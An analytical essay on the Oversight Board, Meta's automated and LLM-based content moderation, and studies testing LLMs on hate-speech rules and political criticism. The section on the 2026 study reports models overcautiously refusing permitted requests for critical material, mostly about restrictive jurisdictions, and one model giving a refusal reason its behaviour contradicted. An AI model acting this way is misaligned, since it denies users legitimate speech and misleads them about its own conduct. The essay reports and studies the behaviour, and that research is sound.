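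Monteiro and colleagues used Instagram's published totals to estimate roughly how many mistaken nudity removals had gone uncorrected. Instagram restored 108,300 pieces of content in the first quarter of 2020, but only about 3,200 or 3,300 in each of the next two, when the pandemic had stopped user appeals. They concluded that around 100,000 mistaken removals had probably gone uncorrected. This assumes that Instagram removed similar amounts of content and made mistakes at a similar rate throughout. The estimate also leaves out mistakes that nobody would have appealed. Even so, it gives a better idea of the scale of the problem than any of the cases the Board chose.

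Individual cases are much better evidence of how errors happen than of how often they happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that Meta's software could remove a post and reject the appeal without a person seeing it. In its 2024 paper, the Board makes the broader claim that automation "works for a large portion of content moderation" but often fails in unusual and important situations. That is plausible, but the Board's cases cannot establish it.

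### Douek's critique of the Board

Douek doubts that this work has improved moderation as much as the Board's reputation suggests. She accepts that the Board is meaningfully independent, has led to real reforms and has revealed much about Meta's systems. But she argues that it has won legitimacy, in the sense of public acceptance, while neglecting its main tasks.

Douek finds the Board's reasoning shallow. It approved a warning screen on graphic footage from Sudan, then five months later rejected one on a picture of a dead body in Ukraine without explaining the difference. The Al-Shifa decision later explained that the body in Ukraine was far from the camera and there were no clear signs of violence. She also accuses the Board of avoiding the hardest questions. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension, it criticised Facebook's procedure and sent the decision back to the company. On nudity,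 it told Meta to develop criteria that respect human rights but did not say what they should be. The breast cancer decision also left that question open, because Facebook's existing exception was enough to decide the case.

Douek's criticism of how the Board measures success matters most for automation. The Board often assumes that more notices, reasons and appeals will improve moderation, and it tracks whether Meta adopts its recommendations more closely than whether they help anyone. The Board reported that more posts were reaching human reviewers, but Douek argues that this is a benefit in itself only to someone who values procedure for its own sake. The Polish case supports her argument, since the human reviewers also made the wrong decision.

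Douek puts much of this down to the Board's position. The Board needs public approval so that ignoring it would hurt Meta, but Meta can stop cooperating if the Board demands too much. Rebuking the company over procedure is safer than making a controversial decision about speech.

The Board has evidence that people use the features it asked Meta for. At its suggestion, Meta let users say in an appeal that a post was, for example, a joke or an attempt to raise awareness. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals, and about 80% of those appealing used the option. Meta also began to warn users before they publish something that may break a rule, and these warnings appeared on more than 100 million pieces of content in 12 weeks of 2023. Turner reports that Meta now notifies nearly all affected users when it restricts a post under local law after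 a government report. These figures show how many people the changes reached, but they don't show whether Meta then made better decisions.

One figure comes closer to what Douek wants because it measures speech on the platform rather than Meta's paperwork. After the Board ruled on an Iranian protest post in January 2023, Instagram posts containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" (roughly "death to Khamenei") rose by 29%, although events in Iran could also have affected how often people used the slogan. The figure comes from the Board's five-year report, as summarised in Mr Branding's blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025).

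The best reply to Douek is that appeals can improve a whole system as well as help individual users. In the Colombian case, 210 successful appeals were a clear sign that the matching bank contained a mistake, and the Board asked Meta to check the bank whenever appeals showed such a pattern. A single correction there could prevent thousands of wrongful removals. Under Suzor's rule-of-law argument, users are also entitled to know why they lost a post, even if the explanation doesn't change the error rate. This reply answers Douek's suspicion of procedure better than it answers her demand for proof, which would require Meta to publish results from the kind of audit the Board recommended in 2021, based on a representative sample of automated removals.

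## Suzor's experiments with language models

Suzor has also studied whether LLMs could avoid some of the mistakes that appeals and audits correct only after a system has made them. He and Lucinda Nelson, a colleague at QUT, tested how well the models apply hate speech rules. He later led a Board study of how models respond to requests for political criticism.

### Why classifiers fail marginalised users

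Suzor and Nelson blame the way companies train and test classifiers. Companies typically test a classifier by how consistently it agrees with human reviewers. Most posts are easy to judge, so a classifier can do well on this test while failing on borderline posts and rarer kinds of violation. It also has less training data for those cases, because the data is most plentiful for common violations in widely used languages. Suzor and Nelson expect the extra errors to fall mainly on groups that are already marginalised. These groups also receive more threats and harassment, so they suffer from the abuse a classifier misses as well as from its wrongful removals.

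On their project's website, Suzor and Nelson add that most tools for detecting "toxicity" detect strong wording instead. These tools flag in-group jokes, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech (speech that answers or condemns hate, often by quoting it), but miss hatred that is polite, coded or disguised as humour. Changing the confidence threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

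### GPT-4 and the Board's hate speech cases

An LLM might do better because it can work from a rule written in ordinary language. In their pilot study, Suzor and Nelson gave Meta's hate speech policy to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, along with descriptions of posts the Board had ruled on. They wanted it to distinguish hate speech from content that may be harmful but breaks no rule, and to recognise reclaimed slurs and counterspeech.

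The researchers developed a chain of prompts that split each decision into smaller tasks. They divided the policy into short steps because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. They also asked the model to reason step by step, added some of its failed answers to the prompts as examples, and built in automated checks for errors. They wanted sound reasons as well as correct outcomes, because a person can check a stated reason against the rule.

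GPT-4 reached the Board's result in 13 (87%) of the 15 hate speech decisions published up to late 2023. That is a good result on cases that many people thought only human experts could judge, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on new posts. With only 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 62% to 96%, and even that range is too generous because it is valid only if the cases were new to the system. Suzor and Nelson refined their prompts on the same decisions they used to test them, so some of the success may come from fitting the prompts to those cases. GPT-4 may also have encountered some of the decisions in training, since the Board publishes them with full reasons.

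The researchers didn't have the original posts either. They worked from the Board's summaries and tried to remove anything that revealed the Board's interpretation. For a case about a video, they had ChatGPT turn the Board's description into a plausible, invented transcript. A summary can make the model's task much easier. In a case like the Polish one, a sentence saying that the curtains have the colours of the transgender flag already states most of what a moderator has to notice.

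Suzor and Nelson later tried newer models on the Board's cases and on 20 posts that Dias Oliva and colleagues published in 2021. Ten of the posts were counterspeech that Perspective had wrongly flagged, and ten were politely worded hatred that it had missed. The table gives the share of correct answers when a model reasoned step by step without worked examples, and with a "mix of 8 experts", which apparently combines eight answers.

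| Posts and method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 posts, step by step | 93% | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| 20 posts, mix of 8 | 88% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| Board cases, step by step | 88% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Board cases, mix of 8 | 78% | 80% | 82% | 79% |

The mix helped every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did worse with it on both sets. A gap of a few points means little on sets this small. Dias Oliva and colleagues picked the 20 posts because Perspective had failed on them, so the results on those posts also can't show how much LLMs improve on Perspective in general. All four models date from 2024 and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

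### What other researchers found

Tests of commercial tools support Suzor and Nelson's complaint about strong wording. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries in 2024 to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective. They used posts that people had labelled, half of them hateful and half harmless. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful posts in a set of long comments where the hate was mostly explicit, and 75% in a set where the hate was implicit and many posts were machine-written. It rarely flagged harmless posts in either set, whereas Google's other service flagged 58% of the harmless long comments.

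The services often treated the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. In one set of 400 posts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. But some of the errors came from where the threshold was set. Given one hateful and one harmless post from the implicit set, Perspective would have scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, yet most of the hateful posts still fell below the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds.

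LLMs have trouble with reclaimed slurs too. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four built for moderation on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. They compared the models' answers with the majority view of people from the targeted communities. The models scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a model that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that figure, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed within Black communities.

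Suzor and Nelson's method depends on models following written rules, so the effect of those definitions matters. The definitions improved the decisions of four systems but made those of two worse. One of the four, ShieldGemma, improved because it became more lenient towards all the posts, including the derogatory ones, which is much like raising a threshold. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the definition of reclaimed use, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", appeared in explanations of why a post was reclaimed, and other wording from the prompt appeared in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A model can therefore closely repeat a rule in its explanation without having applied the rule well. A platform that sent users such explanations would appear to meet Suzor's demand for an explanation while telling them little about why it had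 removed their posts.

Chance and Chang used old and mostly small models with a single set of definitions, which is a cruder method than a chain of prompts. Their results don't rule out much better performance by the models that platforms use now. The answers they used for comparison are also open to dispute. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected those judgments from 21 community members, who often disagreed with one another. On a similar scale, their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. They disagreed even though they were a fairly narrow group, recruited from networks for people interested in AI and not representative of their communities. This is partly because a short post often doesn't reveal who is speaking or to whom. A better model can't recover that information from the text alone, although a platform could supply some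 of it from the conversation or the user's profile.

### The 2026 study of political criticism

In 2026 Suzor led a study for the Oversight Board that tested what LLMs will write, rather than how they judge other people's posts. In March the team sent requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

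The team used seven requests. Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a leader or institution, and two asked for a justification of violence or a violent satire. The team sent each request to every model five times for each of four targets per jurisdiction, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. Of the 14,000 attempts, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

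The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. These percentages cover only the flyer and limerick requests, which produced at most 4,000 responses. Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and they refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence.

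The team counted a response as a refusal if it declined outright or if it produced a flyer that merely praised its target or stayed neutral. People labelled 1,090 responses, which the team used to build seven LLM-based classifiers, one for each request. The classifiers then labelled the full set. To check them, two reviewers separately judged each of 390 other responses without seeing the classifier's answer. The classifiers matched the reviewers' final decision on 380 of these, or 97%, so labelling errors are too rare to explain a gap of 20 percentage points. The check also shows an LLM applying a written rule very accurately, though to a much easier question than whether a joke is hateful.

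The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for critical material that the study reports for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
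| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made one model with a large gap and another with none, so an LLM can evidently be built without the gap. The researchers saw only the models' outputs, so they couldn't determine what caused it. A model might have picked up a country's habits of speech from its training text, or learned during later safety training to avoid anything that looks risky. A company might also have restricted the model deliberately.

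The models' stated reasons for refusing do not always match their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to produce a flyer against Turkey's president on the ground that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time. The Board warns that such explanations can mislead users because they sound like factual accounts of how the model works.

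The wording of the flyer request makes the results harder to interpret. It began by stating that there was a protest in the jurisdiction concerned, so a request for a flyer against the Thai king suggested that someone would hand it out in Thailand, where that could lead to prison. Some refusals mentioned danger to the people involved. The Board argues that the same reluctance could affect demonstrators in Brisbane who want to criticise China or Saudi Arabia. That is plausible, but the team didn't test it. The queries came from an Australian internet address, but the flyer request didn't describe a protest in Australia. The limerick request avoided this problem because it didn't mention a protest, and models generally refused it less often.

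The study is also smaller than it looks from the number of responses, because its main comparison is between five jurisdictions and five others, all chosen by the researchers. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the estimated odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27). A real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain. Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, since it protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Models may be refusing requests about politically sensitive subjects in general, not only about places with restrictive laws.

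When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments in the permissive group. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, but often because of the risk. Of 232 responses that advised against such protests, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 similar responses about permissive jurisdictions. DeepSeek-V3 was an extreme case, answering all 60 opinion requests about China favourably.

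In *An Export We Don't Want*, an article under his own name, Suzor writes that many of the effects could come from "inadequate due diligence rather than deliberate censorship". He wants AI companies to disclose how they train and test models, and when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer. He also wants them to look for risks to human rights before harm occurs, with independent experts continuing to check their work. The Board's report adds that companies should publish their policy on government demands and tell users which restriction caused a refusal. A company could easily disclose a restriction it had imposed on purpose, but it would find it much harder to explain a refusal that emerged from training, because its own engineers might not know the cause.

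The legal commentator Clay Calvert welcomed the study. In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), he contrasts the study's data with the mostly hypothetical examples in an American regulator's proposal on ideological distortion in AI. He accepts that the cause of the results is unknown but still calls them censorship, a word that fits better if someone intended the restriction.

None of this shows how LLMs would moderate political posts. A model that won't write a flyer against the Saudi government might still correctly decide that Meta's rules allow a flyer written by someone else. To find out, researchers would have to give the models finished posts about different governments and compare their decisions under the same rule. The study is still a reason to run that test, because a similar unnoticed bias in a moderation system would affect posts people have already written.

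### Meta's move from reviewers to LLMs

Meta has meanwhile begun using LLMs for moderation on a very large scale. In March 2026 it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said that in early tests the new systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said they could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it consistently outperforms existing methods.

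Meta's early results feature solicitation and scams heavily, but Suzor and Nelson were worried about other kinds of post. A system that is excellent at spotting fake shops can still be poor at recognising reclaimed slurs. Meta later claimed 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but that figure is an average, the kind of measure that Suzor and Nelson criticise for hiding failures on rarer cases.

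Meta's published error rate doesn't help much either. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, which would allow up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. The figure doesn't show what share of removals were correct, though Meta describes it as data on precision. It also covers late 2025, before most of the change to LLMs, and Meta says a bug briefly more than doubled false positives in that period.

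The change has moved faster than the March announcement suggested. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report in which an insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the company had too little oversight for such a rapid change. The newspaper also reported that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its purpose is better quality. Staff had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently been told to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. Switching models could affect which posts stay up even if the rules stay the same, since Suzor and Nelson's scores varied considerably between models given the same task.

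Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to the same report. That may reduce the advantage Suzor and Nelson hoped to gain from LLMs. They wanted a model to reason from the written rule, whereas a model trained to copy reviewers can also learn their mistakes. Reviewers in the Polish case followed faulty guidance, and a model trained on their decisions could have consistently repeated the error.

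In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess", as Dupré recounts. They said that when they tried to raise a problem, the team responsible sometimes no longer existed. Users also found it harder to have mistakes corrected, even if they knew someone at the company. Meta rejected the criticism and pointed to its test results and appeals process. The employees' accounts don't give an error rate, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may judge the change harshly, but they are well placed to know whether anyone is left to deal with difficult cases.

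The Board's four co-chairs, including Aswad and Carozza, had responded to Meta's plan in March in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They thought it could reduce wrongful removals, improve explanations to users and spare reviewers from disturbing material, but warned about bias, invented facts and poor understanding of sarcasm and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight.

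On October 1 the Oversight Board invited evidence for a new study of LLM moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, how well LLMs handle less common languages, and how outsiders should audit them. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, which could show it how the models perform on real posts. Neither Suzor's experiments nor the other researchers' tests could do this. Whether the public learns the error rates will depend partly on what Meta lets the Board publish, as it did in the Colombian case.
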